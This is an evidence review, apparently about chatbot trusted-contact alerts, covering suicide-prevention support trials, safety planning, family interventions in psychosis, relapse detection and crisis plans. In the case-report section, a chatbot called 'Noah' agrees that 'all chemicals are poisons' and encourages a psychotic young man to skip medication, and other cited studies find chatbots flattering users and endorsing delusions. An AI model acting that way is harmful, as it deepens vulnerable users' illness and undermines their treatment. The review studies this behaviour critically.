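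The vital interests exception is a weak basis for telling others without consent. For health data, it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An unconscious person would qualify, but a suicidal user who can still type often wouldn't. Samaritans cited vital interests to defend Radar, and that argument had a similar weakness.

Referring users to the police without their consent is therefore harder to justify in Europe than sending an alert they signed up for. When Facebook began in 2017 to use software to find suicidal posts, it left out the European Union. If Meta wants to scan private conversations with Meta AI there for the same purpose, it will have to explain what has changed.

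European law also requires that people be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If OpenAI relies on explicit consent, a European user who removes the contact while reviewers are considering an alert should normally be able to stop it.

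## Trials in which suicidal patients named their supporters

Clinicians asked suicidal patients to name supporters long before chatbots did, and researchers have tested whether it helps. Most of the evidence concerns two methods. In the Youth-Nominated Support Team, staff train and coach adults the teenager has chosen. In safety planning, patients list the people they would turn to in a crisis and decide for themselves whether to call them.

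### The Youth-Nominated Support Team

Cheryl King and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed the program for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospital, when the risk of another suicide attempt is especially high. While still in hospital, the teenager names caring adults from family, school or the community. A mental health professional helps the teenager choose, and a parent or guardian must approve each adult, according to the University of Michigan's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*.

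Each adult then attends a session of about an hour. It covers the teenager's diagnosis and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide, emergency services and how to talk with the teenager, according to CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*, a review on a US Justice Department site. For three months, staff encourage the adults to contact the teenager every week, listen to any worries and support treatment. Staff also phone each adult weekly to give advice.

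King's team tested an earlier version on 289 teenagers in hospital. It lasted six months and let them include one friend of their own age among their supporters. *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* (King, Kramer and colleagues, 2006) found no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts. Girls in the program did report a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but only in an analysis of those who received the treatment. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the original random groups, because girls who went through with the treatment may have differed from those who didn't.

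For the second trial, the researchers allowed only adults as supporters and shortened the program to three months. They recruited 448 patients aged 13 to 17 at two American hospitals between 2002 and 2005. All had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks, and about three-quarters had attempted suicide at some point. The researchers randomly assigned 223 to the program plus usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone. Patients in the program named an average of 3.4 adults each.

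The results, published in 2009, showed that the program had no effect on suicide attempts over a year of follow-up. Among teenagers who had made several earlier attempts, suicidal thoughts declined faster with the program in the first six weeks, but the advantage didn't last. Among the rest, those in the program coped slightly better with daily life at three and 12 months. CrimeSolutions rated the program "No Effects" in 2014.

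The supporters did much of what the researchers asked. Each contacted the teenager an average of 9.5 times in 12 weeks, mostly in person, according to the National Mentoring Resource Center's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*. But almost a third of the teenagers had fewer than two supporters who stayed in touch throughout. An alert may arrive years after a trusted contact accepted the role. If some supporters lose touch within three months despite a weekly call from a professional, some trusted contacts will surely have lost touch with the user by then.

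The Center suggests other reasons for the weak results. Parents may have rejected adults whom the teenager would have found most helpful, and a coach or neighbor may have found it hard to start talking about suicide. King's team also wondered whether so much attention made some teenagers feel like more of a burden, though they had no data on this.

### Deaths over the next 11 to 14 years

The program looks much better in a later study of deaths. King, Arango and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, searched national death records for all 448 participants, 11 to 14 years after their time in hospital. Thirteen of those who had received only usual treatment had died, compared with two of those in the program. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019), a review by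 an American philanthropy, gives the causes:

| Cause of death | Usual treatment only (225 people) | Support team plus usual treatment (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 8 | 0 |
| Suicide | 3 | 1 |
| Traffic accident | 1 | 0 |
| Homicide | 0 | 1 |
| Heart infection related to drug use | 1 | 0 |
| All causes | 13 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |

There are good reasons to doubt that the program really prevents five out of six deaths among suicidal teenagers. That would be an extraordinary effect, since no earlier treatment for this group had reduced mortality.

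One limitation is the small number of deaths. King and colleagues estimated that the death rate was 6.6 times as high without the program, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 29. Three more deaths in the program group would have made the difference statistically insignificant by the usual standard. The difference in confirmed suicides, three against one, could easily be due to chance. Some overdoses may have been unrecognized suicides, but the records can't show how many.

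Another reason is that the researchers hadn't chosen deaths as a main outcome in advance. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. The mortality result was stronger, with a p-value of 0.004, but the chance of at least one result that strong among 20 such outcomes would still be about 8%. Arnold Ventures judged the trial well conducted but, for this reason, called for another to rule out a false positive.

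It is also unclear how three months of support could prevent deaths a decade later when it hadn't reduced attempts in the first year. The most plausible explanation is that the adults encouraged teenagers to get treatment. In the year after their hospital stay, teenagers in the program attended an average of 26.2 therapy sessions, compared with 22.5 in the other group, and 12.1% received outpatient drug or alcohol treatment, compared with 6.0% in the other group.

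This is encouraging because most of the deaths in the usual-treatment group were drug-related. But the difference between 12.1% and 6.0% is only about 14 people, and drug treatment alone could explain the 11 fewer deaths only if most of those 14 would otherwise have died. The program group had reported more drug and alcohol use at the start, which may partly explain why more of them went into treatment, but also makes their lower death rate more surprising.

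CrimeSolutions raised its rating to "Promising" after reviewing the mortality study in 2020. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center was more cautious, noting in *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality* that so few deaths make it very difficult to draw conclusions. That caution seems right. The result is a strong reason to run a larger trial, but telling users that naming a trusted contact makes them six times less likely to die would be a mistake.

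### Safety planning

The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the Safety Planning Intervention, in which patients work through their safety plan in a set order. They start with things they can do alone, then turn to people and places that offer distraction, then to friends or relatives they can ask for help, and finally to professionals and emergency services.

The plan separates people who can offer distraction from people who can help with the crisis. A patient can watch football with a brother without mentioning the crisis, and ask a friend for help only if that isn't enough. An automated alert doesn't allow for this first step, because the contact learns about the danger immediately.

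Stanley, Brown and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2018. At five emergency departments for American veterans, suicidal patients made a safety plan and then received at least two follow-up calls from staff. Patients at four other departments received usual care. Over six months, 36 of 1,186 patients with safety plans (3.0%) showed suicidal behavior, compared with 24 of 454 (5.3%) in usual care.

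The difference is large, but the researchers didn't assign patients or hospitals at random. The hospitals that offered safety planning may have had better staff or less severely ill patients, and statistical adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody measured. The patients with safety plans also received the calls, so the study can't show how much the plan alone helped.

Ivan Miller's team tested a similar combination of screening, safety planning and follow-up calls with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight emergency departments. Brown University (2017) reported that the risk of a new attempt was 20% lower than with standard care, and the total number of attempts was 30% lower. This study wasn't randomized either. It compared patients treated in successive periods, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the difference.

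The strongest evidence so far comes from *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial in two American jails. The trial enrolled 800 people who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act, and the analysis covered the 655 who were released. About half had made a safety plan with a clinician, who then aimed to call them at least four times over six months. The others received standard care, with extra monitoring and emergency referrals.

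Over the next year, the group with safety plans had 42% fewer suicide events (attempts, preparations and suicide-related hospital stays) and 55% fewer attempts. But about the same share of each group had no events, 45% with safety plans and 47% in standard care. The benefit came mainly from fewer people having many events. Ten or more events occurred in 3.5% of those with safety plans, compared with 8.6% of those in standard care.

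These results matter for trusted contacts because 39% of the participants had experienced psychotic symptoms and 33% had experienced mania or a milder form of it. A history of these illnesses doesn't make safety planning useless. But the trial excluded anyone without a telephone or without people through whom the researchers could reach them, so it provides little evidence about the most isolated patients.

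The trial by Weinstock and colleagues also gives only weak support to the idea that friends produced the effect. Participants' sense of belonging explained about 5% of the effect on suicide events, and better problem-solving about 9%. Perhaps the calls from clinicians mattered most, although participants completed only 2.4 of them on average. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a recent review, concludes that safety planning seems to work better with follow-up calls or other continuing care than alone.

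Patients do contact the people named on their plans. In interviews for *Context, Timing and Individualized Care*, people described calling a sister, mother or partner, or asking to stay at someone's house so as not to be alone. One had sent the plan to close friends in advance "so that they would know what to do". Sharing a plan in advance would be a useful addition to Trusted Contact, because the alert itself could stay brief if the user had already told the contact what helps.

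### How friends and relatives respond

There is a good case for involving people without training. *Public involvement in suicide prevention* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2009) points out that most people who die by suicide are not under specialist mental health care, and that around half have not recently seen their family doctor. Family and friends may be the only ones who know that something is wrong.

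Relatives often don't know how to interpret a suicidal person's warnings. *Associations of training to assist a suicidal person with subsequent quality*, an Australian study, cites research finding that about a third to a half of people who die by suicide explicitly tell their family of their intention. Others give unclear signs that relatives misread. Some relatives feel uncomfortable raising the subject, and others respond so dismissively or disapprovingly that the person stops talking. An alert could help relatives who miss the signs and perhaps give hesitant ones a reason to ask, but it won't make dismissive relatives respond more kindly.

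*Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* (Marshall, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 studies, most based on interviews. Carers first reacted with profound anxiety and watched the person closely for signs of danger. Many didn't know how to offer support after a crisis, and some struggled to get professional help. Earlier research cited in the review describes carers torn between guarding the person constantly and respecting their independence.

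This seems bleaker than the MMGuardian survey, in which most parents coped fairly well after an alert. The two findings could both be true, since a parent can handle the first conversation well and still be exhausted after months of worry. The survey covered the first two weeks, while many of the carers had lived through a suicide attempt or a hospital stay.

Marshall and colleagues also cite evidence that caring for a suicidal relative can worsen the carer's mental and physical health. Patients worry about this too. In *Developing a Co‐Produced Practice Framework to Support Personalised Safety Planning for Adults*, most participants wanted family or friends involved in their safety plans, but only after an individual discussion, and they wanted those people to have support too. One thought it would help if relatives had their own safety plan. OpenAI kindly and correctly reassures contacts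 that they aren't responsible for the user's safety, but a mother who can't reach her son at midnight is unlikely to find much comfort in that.

Less is known about friends, whom many adults would presumably choose as their contact. The studies in the review are mostly about parents, partners and other relatives. A Swiss study of 18 people close to someone suicidal included only two friends. Friends may be calmer than parents, or they may feel less obliged to act.

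### The gap between these programs and an automated alert

Staff in King's program would make about 40 calls for every patient, since each teenager had 3.4 supporters on average and each supporter got a weekly call for 12 weeks. They also ran training sessions. OpenAI, by contrast, sends one trusted contact a short message and offers guidance online. If the full program didn't reduce attempts within a year, it isn't safe to assume that a message will.

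The clinician's help in choosing supporters would be especially hard to replace. Staff who have met the family can ask why a teenager wants to name one uncle and avoid another. In a version for young people on probation, listed on the trial site Syfrah, the caregiver must approve each adult and a specialist must also judge them appropriate. ChatGPT checks little more than whether the contact is an adult who accepts the invitation.

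Having several supporters also protects against one of them being unavailable. Suppose each has a 70% chance of responding within an hour. With one contact, the user has a 30% chance of hearing from nobody in that time. With three, the chance is under 3% if their availability is independent, but it could be higher at 4am, when they may all be asleep. More contacts also means more people learn about the crisis, so users should be able to choose how many they want.

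Perhaps the biggest difference is that King's supporters get in touch every week, whether or not anyone has detected danger. They can therefore help a teenager who hides suicidal thoughts, and there are no false alarms. But an alert may arrive on the night the user needs someone, whereas a weekly call could come three days too late. These trials didn't test whether that timing makes up for the lack of training and regular contact.

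Software might close part of the gap. The University of Michigan has tested a web-based version of its program in a study with a planned 78 participants, according to MedPath's *Digital Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST) Program*. *Building toward a text-based intervention for parents of suicidal adolescents* describes a pilot trial of text messages for 120 parents of suicidal teenagers after emergency care. The texts were closer to coaching than to alerts, because they encouraged parents to take steps to prevent another crisis.

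OpenAI could try something similar without hiring thousands of clinicians. It could train contacts when they accept the invitation, instead of leaving them to read guidance during an emergency, and write to them again the next day and the next week. It could offer this to a randomly chosen half of new contacts, then ask users and contacts how they were doing a month after an alert.

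## Family involvement and relapse signatures in psychosis and bipolar disorder

Just over half of people who have a first episode of psychosis relapse within three or four years, according to *Systematic review of early warning signs of relapse and behavioural antecedents* (Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues, 2023). Clinicians have long worked with families to prevent relapse, with much clearer results than the support programs for suicidal teenagers. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact covers only suicide, but this research gives a fair idea of what an alert for psychosis or mania would need in order to help.

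### Teaching families about the illness

In a family intervention, clinicians supplement ordinary treatment by meeting the patient's relatives, often with the patient present. The simplest kind is family psychoeducation, which teaches relatives about schizophrenia and its treatment. Other programs add crisis planning or skills training, or try to improve relationships within the family.

In 2022 Alessandro Rodolico and colleagues published a network meta-analysis of 90 randomized trials with 10,340 participants. This method can compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other, as long as each has been tested against a common comparison. Here the common comparison was mostly usual care, typically antipsychotic medication, psychiatric appointments and access to community services, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Family Interventions Benefit People With Schizophrenia* (2022).

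Nine of the 11 kinds of family intervention significantly reduced relapse over 12 months. About 10% of patients relapsed with basic psychoeducation, compared with 37% in usual care (odds ratio 0.18, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). The odds of relapse are the number of people who relapse divided by the number who don't. The least effective of the nine, community-based care that involved relatives, had an odds ratio of 0.63, which would reduce a 37% relapse rate to about 27%.

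The results suggest that psychoeducation would prevent one relapse a year for about every four families, which may be too optimistic. Rodolico's team had only moderate to very low confidence in the comparisons. Psychoeducation also, oddly, seemed to work less well when programs added skills training, perhaps because the simpler programs happened to enroll patients who were easier to help. Lisa Dixon, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, drew the safer conclusion that several different approaches work.

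A simple program can still be long. *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia*, a review drawing on two earlier meta-analyses, reports that programs with at least 12 sessions had larger effects than shorter ones.

The two kinds of intervention that did not significantly reduce relapse were psychoeducation lasting only one or two sessions and intervention focused on crises. These are also the most similar to alerting a trusted contact. They may still have a modest benefit that the trials missed, but a trusted contact gets even less preparation than the families in those trials did.

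Kim Mueser, a psychologist at Boston University, thinks family interventions worked partly because clinicians and relatives stayed in close touch, which made it easier to monitor treatment. An alert from a chatbot company doesn't put the contact in touch with a clinician. Dixon said that clinics barely use family interventions, and Mueser said this is because "it's nobody's job" to provide them.

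Dixon would begin by asking patients which of their family's actions help and which don't, and would let them influence which relatives attend. A company could ask users the same questions before they name a trusted contact.

### Critical relatives

Patients relapse more often if they live with or are close to relatives who criticize them a lot. Researchers study this using "expressed emotion", a concept from the 1950s that covers a relative's critical comments, hostility, emotional over-involvement and warmth. Over-involvement includes extreme self-sacrifice and treating an adult patient like a small child. In the standard method, the Camberwell Family Interview, a researcher talks to the relative about the patient and classifies the relative's expressed emotion as high or low.

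Ma, Chan and colleagues, in *The predictive power of expressed emotion and its components in relapse*, pooled 30 studies that followed 1,853 patients, most of them with schizophrenia. The odds of relapse were 3.74 times as high when expressed emotion was high (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 5.09). In an older review, *Recent Developments in Expressed Emotion and Schizophrenia*, Kavanagh (1992) reported a median relapse rate of 48% with high expressed emotion and 21% with low.

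About half of the families in the studies that Ma and colleagues pooled had high expressed emotion. High expressed emotion was linked much more strongly to relapse within a year (an odds ratio of 4.90) than to later relapse (2.09).

The evidence is less clear on which attitudes matter. Criticism alone had an odds ratio of 2.22 for relapse, but the result was no longer statistically significant after Ma and colleagues removed two studies with a high risk of bias. Over-involvement alone didn't significantly predict relapse. Patients with warm relatives had about a third of the odds of relapse, though only two studies, with a total of 116 patients, measured this. A father who worries too much may therefore be a good contact, and a safer choice than a critical one.

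### Whether criticism causes relapse

Someone who is becoming psychotic may be up all night, accuse relatives of spying or refuse to wash. Relatives may then criticize them more, so the illness may be partly causing the criticism. *Expressed Emotion in Families*, a critical review, concluded that expressed emotion may predict relapse but that there was no evidence it causes it. The review also objected that treatments based on the idea tend to blame relatives.

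According to *Integrating the Family in the Treatment of Psychotic Disorders*, several studies suggest that expressed emotion is lower in the earliest phases of psychosis and rises over time, which gives some support to the idea that living with the illness wears families down. Ma and colleagues also had to pool crude odds ratios, which don't adjust for how ill the patients were to begin with.

But relatives' criticism doesn't depend only on the patient's condition. *Predictors of criticism and emotional over-involvement in relatives of early psychosis patients* assessed 91 patients and their relatives. Relatives who were more anxious, or who blamed the patient more, were more critical even after the researchers accounted for the patient's symptoms and functioning. Six months later, relatives' anxiety still predicted criticism.

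Trials show that working with relatives reduces relapse, but this may not be because it lowers expressed emotion. Ma and colleagues note that family interventions haven't clearly reduced overall expressed emotion. The benefit may instead come from relatives who understand the illness and so are better at helping the patient keep taking medication.

The most plausible account is that symptoms frighten relatives, who then criticize the patient, and the stress of the criticism makes the symptoms worse. If so, even a correct alert carries some risk, because it is likely to make the contact more anxious. A false alert could start an argument in a home where nothing was wrong. Careful wording could reduce these risks, for example by suggesting that the contact ask how the person has been sleeping instead of challenging their beliefs.

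### Expressed emotion in bipolar disorder

Butzlaff and Hooley (1998), in *Expressed Emotion and Psychiatric Relapse*, found that expressed emotion had an even larger effect in mood disorders than in schizophrenia. But "mood disorders" includes ordinary depression, and the evidence for bipolar disorder is thin. Tong, Dye and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder*, found only seven studies, with 528 participants.

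High expressed emotion was generally associated with relapse in these studies, but more with depression than with mania. In an American study of 64 people, it was associated with 5.39 times the odds of another depressive episode, but not with manic episodes. Another American study, of 125 people, linked it to more severe depression but not to earlier relapse. The largest difference came from a study of only 12 people, in which everyone in the high expressed emotion group relapsed and nobody in the low group did.

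A critical contact may therefore be more likely to worsen the depression that often follows mania than the mania itself, though seven small studies can't establish this. Depression matters here because many people with bipolar disorder become suicidal during it.

In one of the studies, 81 British patients reported how critical they felt their relatives were, and those who perceived more criticism had more than three times the odds of hospital admission. ChatGPT could help users choose a better contact by asking them the same question during setup and suggesting someone else if they answer "very".

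### How patient and relatives work out a relapse signature

Even a kind, well-informed contact needs to know when to act. The British psychologist Max Birchwood developed a way to identify each patient's relapse signature, or personal warning signs, while the patient is well.

The clinician usually starts with the most recent episode and draws a timeline of the weeks before it. The patient marks events that are easy to date, such as a birthday or a holiday, and then tries to remember what was different around each of them. Cards describing common early signs can help, since the patient can pick out the ones that applied and put them in order. Relatives add what they noticed, often including changes the patient missed or has forgotten. The clinician, patient and relatives may then repeat the exercise for earlier episodes, because a change that came before three episodes is much better evidence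 than one that came before a single episode.

The order in which the signs appear also matters. One woman's signature might begin with poor sleep, followed by a week of unanswered messages and then a belief that her neighbors are talking about her. Poor sleep alone would be a reason to cut back on work, while the belief about her neighbors would be a reason to see her psychiatrist that day. A patient and clinician can write these responses into a crisis plan, which may also cover what relatives should do.

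Birchwood's team tested early signs of relapse in 1989 with 19 patients. Patients and people who knew them filled in a questionnaire every two weeks for up to nine months, and a cut-off score correctly identified whether the patient relapsed in 14 of the 19 cases (74%). Anxiety, low mood, insomnia, poor concentration and milder forms of psychotic symptoms tended to appear over days and weeks.

That usually leaves time to respond, but not always. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* describes interviews with 145 patients and 80 family members. About half of the patients and 68% of the relatives thought noticeable changes had begun at least a week before the relapse. But 11% of the relatives, and slightly fewer of the patients, put the interval at less than a day. In those cases, even an immediate alert might come too late to prevent the episode, although it could still bring help sooner.

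A signature also requires a previous episode, so it can't help people who are becoming psychotic for the first time.

### How well early signs predict relapse

Gleeson and colleagues reviewed 72 studies with 6,903 participants. Of these studies, 32 tried to predict relapse or a similar deterioration. Sensitivity, the share of relapses that a method detects, ranged from 10% to 95%. Specificity, the share of people who don't relapse and whom the method does not flag, ranged from 38% to 93%.

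Much of this variation reflects a tradeoff between detecting relapses and avoiding false alarms. In one German study of 135 people who had experienced a first episode, general signs of distress detected 95% of relapses but correctly ruled out relapse in only 40% of the people who stayed well. Signs more specific to psychosis detected 49% of relapses and correctly ruled out relapse in 80% of the people who stayed well.

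The last column below gives the precision that alerts with such figures would have in a group where 4% of people relapse in a given month. That is roughly the average rate in the studies Ma and colleagues pooled.

| Method and source of the figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 4% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, 158 German patients | 10% | 93% | 6% |
| Questionnaire, 364 German patients | 72% | 38% | 5% |
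| General signs, 135 first-episode patients | 95% | 40% | 6% |
| Specific signs, the same 135 patients | 49% | 80% | 9% |
| Phone surveys plus sensor data, one American study | 89% | 75% | 13% |
| Median in a 2013 review | 61% | 81% | 12% |
| Pooled estimate by Gleeson and colleagues | 71% | 64% | 8% |

Based on the pooled estimate, a system monitoring 1,000 patients would correctly flag 28 of the 40 who relapse that month and wrongly flag about 346 others, so only one flag in 13 would be right. The studies counted relapses over different periods, so the last column is only a rough guide. In the first study listed, 43% of flags were correct, which implies that about a third of its patients relapsed during follow-up.

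A friend who got 12 false alerts for every correct one would soon stop reading them. But the same flag could be useful if it only prompted the patient to check how they were doing, or a nurse to call. Some of the people flagged by false alerts would still have been sleeping badly or feeling miserable, and might have welcomed the call.

Personal signatures should do better than these general questionnaires because a personal signature leaves out signs that don't matter for that patient. The recent studies give this some support. The best predictions often came from combining short surveys on the patient's phone with data from its sensors, and looking for unusual changes in that patient's own pattern. Gleeson and colleagues caution that many of these studies were exploratory, so some findings may be due to chance.

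Monitoring can also do harm. Fear of relapse predicted relapse in one of the studies, and Gleeson and colleagues warn that watching for early signs may increase this fear. They also worry that people will come to assume that prevention requires surveillance, which would reduce patients' privacy and their say in decisions.

### The EMPOWER trial

EMPOWER tested a phone app that monitors early signs of relapse in people with schizophrenia and related disorders in Glasgow and Australia. In this cluster randomized trial, researchers randomly assigned whole groups of patients to the app or to usual care. The aim was to find out whether a full-scale trial would be feasible, according to the protocol, *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis*.

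Participants answered daily questions in the app about experiences such as hearing voices, suspicious thoughts, anxiety, mood and self-esteem. According to *Using EMPOWER in daily life*, the app also asked about each person's own early signs and let them review their data and keep a diary. Peer support workers helped participants set up the app and phoned them every fortnight for up to 12 months. The researchers gave smartphones to people who didn't have one.

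*Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs* describes how the app spent the first 28 days recording how much each person's answers normally varied, to set a baseline. Individual baselines matter because one person may feel anxious every Sunday evening, while for another a single anxious day is unusual. After that, a clinician assessed any significant change from the person's baseline and decided how to respond.

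The app sent participants advice after each set of questions. If something changed, they could start the response on their own or with a carer or clinician, and the whole clinical team could get involved if the situation looked more serious. The app did not automatically alert a relative whenever a score went up. Given how often early signs are false alarms, this staged approach seems much better than sending every flag straight to a friend.

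The trial had 73 participants, and about 71% of those with the app kept up the monitoring adequately, for an average of 31.5 weeks, according to *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, a later review. Fear of relapse was about half a standard deviation lower with the app than with usual care. This is reassuring, since the monitoring could easily have made people more afraid. However, the researchers linked 13 adverse events to the app.

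A trial of 73 people is far too small to show whether an app prevents relapse. The trial also can't show whether the benefit came from the app, from the fortnightly calls, or from knowing that a clinician was paying attention. A chatbot company could copy the app fairly easily, but the calls and the clinician's attention would require staff.

### The 19-year-old and "Noah"

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man whose family and chatbot each had part of the evidence that something was wrong. He had previously seen a school counselor for social anxiety. When he came to a first-episode psychosis clinic, he believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission", and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages.

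He started an antipsychotic, paliperidone, and his parents helped him take it. After six weeks he had improved only a little. His parents reported that he was becoming more secretive and avoiding people. He used to spend a few hours a day on games and social media, but now he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah.

His parents could see that he was hiding something, but they didn't know what. A peer support worker he had come to trust learned that he was talking to the chatbot for several hours a day. He described it as "the only person that understands me". When he expressed doubts about his medication, the chatbot repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

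The drug had seemed to the clinicians not to work, but part of the problem was probably that he wasn't taking it. With his agreement and his parents', they switched him to a long-acting injection. They told him they were concerned that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but avoided arguing about whether it was right. They also explained in weekly sessions how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users.

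Together they made a plan in which he deleted his chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory, used it only for brief supervised tasks and joined a social anxiety group that met in person. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and began to say he was disappointed that the chatbot had misled him. The injections may explain most of the improvement, since his stability closely tracked how regularly he took them. Their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes in a single case, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that poor insight may also have contributed to the missed doses.

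His parents would have learned little from an alert that he might be unwell, because he was already in treatment. The useful information was that he was skipping his medication. But if the company had told them this without asking him, he might have concluded that Noah was spying on him for his parents. The peer support worker learned the same thing without that risk.

### Signs an assistant could see and signs it would miss

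Gleeson and colleagues found that changes in sleep, mood and suspiciousness were the most consistent predictors of worsening psychotic symptoms. An assistant could detect all of these to some degree, but only from what the user types and when. The table gives examples of how common early changes might look to an assistant and to people nearby.

| Early change | In the user's chats | To people nearby |
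|---|---|---|
| Less sleep | Messages at 4am, several nights in a row | Lights on, pacing, exhaustion or unusual energy |
| Withdrawal | Many more hours with the assistant, or sudden silence | Unanswered calls, missed meals, a closed door |
| Suspiciousness | Repeated questions about surveillance or hidden messages | Covered cameras, wariness, refusing food |
| Rising mania | Far more messages, grand plans, abrupt changes of subject | Rapid speech, reckless spending, dangerous driving |
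| Stopping medication | Questions about side effects or skipping doses | Unused pills, missed appointments |
| Self-neglect | Nothing, unless the user mentions it | Unwashed clothes, weight loss, not drinking |

An assistant can have an exact record of a user's messages. The company that runs it could compare this week's messages with those of the past six months, whereas a sister may only vaguely sense that her brother has been texting at odd hours. A user may also tell the assistant about a delusion that they hide from everyone else.

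But most of these signs have innocent explanations. A nurse on night shifts sends messages at 4am, and so does the parent of a newborn. A housemate already knows about the night shifts, but an assistant would have to ask.

Reduced use can also be a warning sign. In one study in the review, people spent less time on their phones before their suspiciousness got worse. A detector that flags only heavy use would miss users who stop trusting the assistant and abandon it. A friend might quickly become worried about them, but to the company they would look like any other customer who had lost interest.

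Finally, comparing users with their own baseline requires keeping a record of their behavior. The 19-year-old's plan sensibly included deleting his chats and turning off memory, which removed much of that record. A company that wants to detect relapse would need to keep at least a summary, such as the usual hours of use, without feeding old delusions back into new conversations. Users could instead enter their own relapse signature, so that the assistant wouldn't have to infer what is normal for them.

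### Detecting psychosis and mania from conversations

There is some evidence that what people type online changes before a relapse. Three of the studies that Gleeson and colleagues reviewed used social media activity or internet searches, and all three found patterns associated with later hospitalization. But they had only 190 participants in total, and people write to a chatbot differently from how they search.

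Augustin and colleagues summarize a 2026 study by Moore and colleagues that analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users' chatbot conversations, an average of more than 20,000 per user. Over 45% of all messages contained delusional content, and over 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or agreed too readily. Users tended to continue the conversation after the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest.

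These users' conversations contained so much delusional material that a detector would have had many chances to flag them. But a study of people in long delusional conversations can't show how often the same method would wrongly flag other people. It also can't show how early the signs appeared, and a flag that came after thousands of messages would be of little use as a warning.

A larger study, by Sharma and colleagues, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for interactions that could distort a user's view of reality. The most severe involved the AI confirming delusions. The study found that users often sought agreement with beliefs the AI had already validated, and rarely used it to test whether those beliefs were true. This method can find worrying exchanges on a large scale, but such an exchange doesn't establish that the user is ill, because a healthy person can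 also get a chatbot to agree with something absurd.

Mania may be harder to recognize from a single conversation. A user who plans three new businesses in one night might be manic or just excited, and the main evidence is how much this differs from their usual behavior. A test that compares users with their own baseline, as EMPOWER's does, would therefore be especially useful for bipolar disorder.

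To test a relapse detector well, researchers would recruit people who have had psychosis or mania and agree to share their chats. Clinicians would interview them regularly, without seeing the detector's results, and record when each episode began. The researchers could then check how many days' warning the detector gave and how often it flagged the same people while they were well. They should also include people without these illnesses who write fiction, practice an unusual religion or enjoy conspiracy theories, because these are the users it is most likely to flag by mistake.

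A company needs much stronger evidence to alert a relative than to change how its chatbot replies. If a detector flags a conversation that seems delusional, the chatbot can stop agreeing, avoid advising against medication and ask about sleep. If the flag is wrong, the user gets a slightly more cautious answer. A mistaken alert to a relative could reveal a private illness, provoke criticism at home or, when the relative already figures in the user's delusion, seem to confirm it.

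## Psychiatric advance directives and joint crisis plans

A patient who knows their relapse signature may still refuse help when the signs appear, because by then they feel fine or distrust the people offering it. Since the 1970s, psychiatrists, lawyers and patients have tried to solve this problem by having people plan for a crisis while they are well. Researchers have tested several kinds of advance plan in randomized trials.

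### Who writes the plan and whether it binds

In a psychiatric advance directive, a patient might list the drugs that have helped, refuse one that had bad side effects and name a relative to speak for them. The patient can write and sign it alone. A joint crisis plan contains much the same kind of information, but the patient and the clinical team agree on it, usually at a meeting run by an independent facilitator.

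In a self-binding directive, the patient goes further and consents in advance to hospital admission or treatment that they expect to refuse later. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any pleas for release. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign it.

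| Document | Who writes it | Who must follow it | Can its author revoke it while ill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric advance directive | The patient, alone or with help | Clinicians, in some countries; elsewhere they can often override it | Depends on local law, and often on whether the author still has capacity |
| Joint crisis plan | The patient and the clinical team | Usually nobody by law, though the team has agreed to it | Yes, in practice, since it rarely has legal force |
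| Self-binding directive | The patient and a clinician | Clinicians, where the law provides for it | No, not in the circumstances it was written for |

A document's legal force depends at least as much on local law as on what the document is called. In Germany, advance directives are binding in psychiatry as well as in other medicine, but no law explicitly covers self-binding directives. The Netherlands has such a law. In England, clinicians can currently give a detained patient most psychiatric treatment even if the patient refused it in advance.

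Even an ordinary directive can be hard to revoke. If the law lets people revoke one only while they have decision-making capacity, it may still apply after a psychotic patient tears it up. But someone who writes a self-binding directive also agrees to the use of force.

### Two English trials with different results

Most trials have measured compulsory admission to a psychiatric hospital. In 2004 Claire Henderson and colleagues published a trial of joint crisis plans with 160 people in southern England. All had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder and had been in hospital in the previous two years. The researchers randomly chose half of them to make a plan. Over the next 15 months, 13% of this group were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of the others (risk ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.95).

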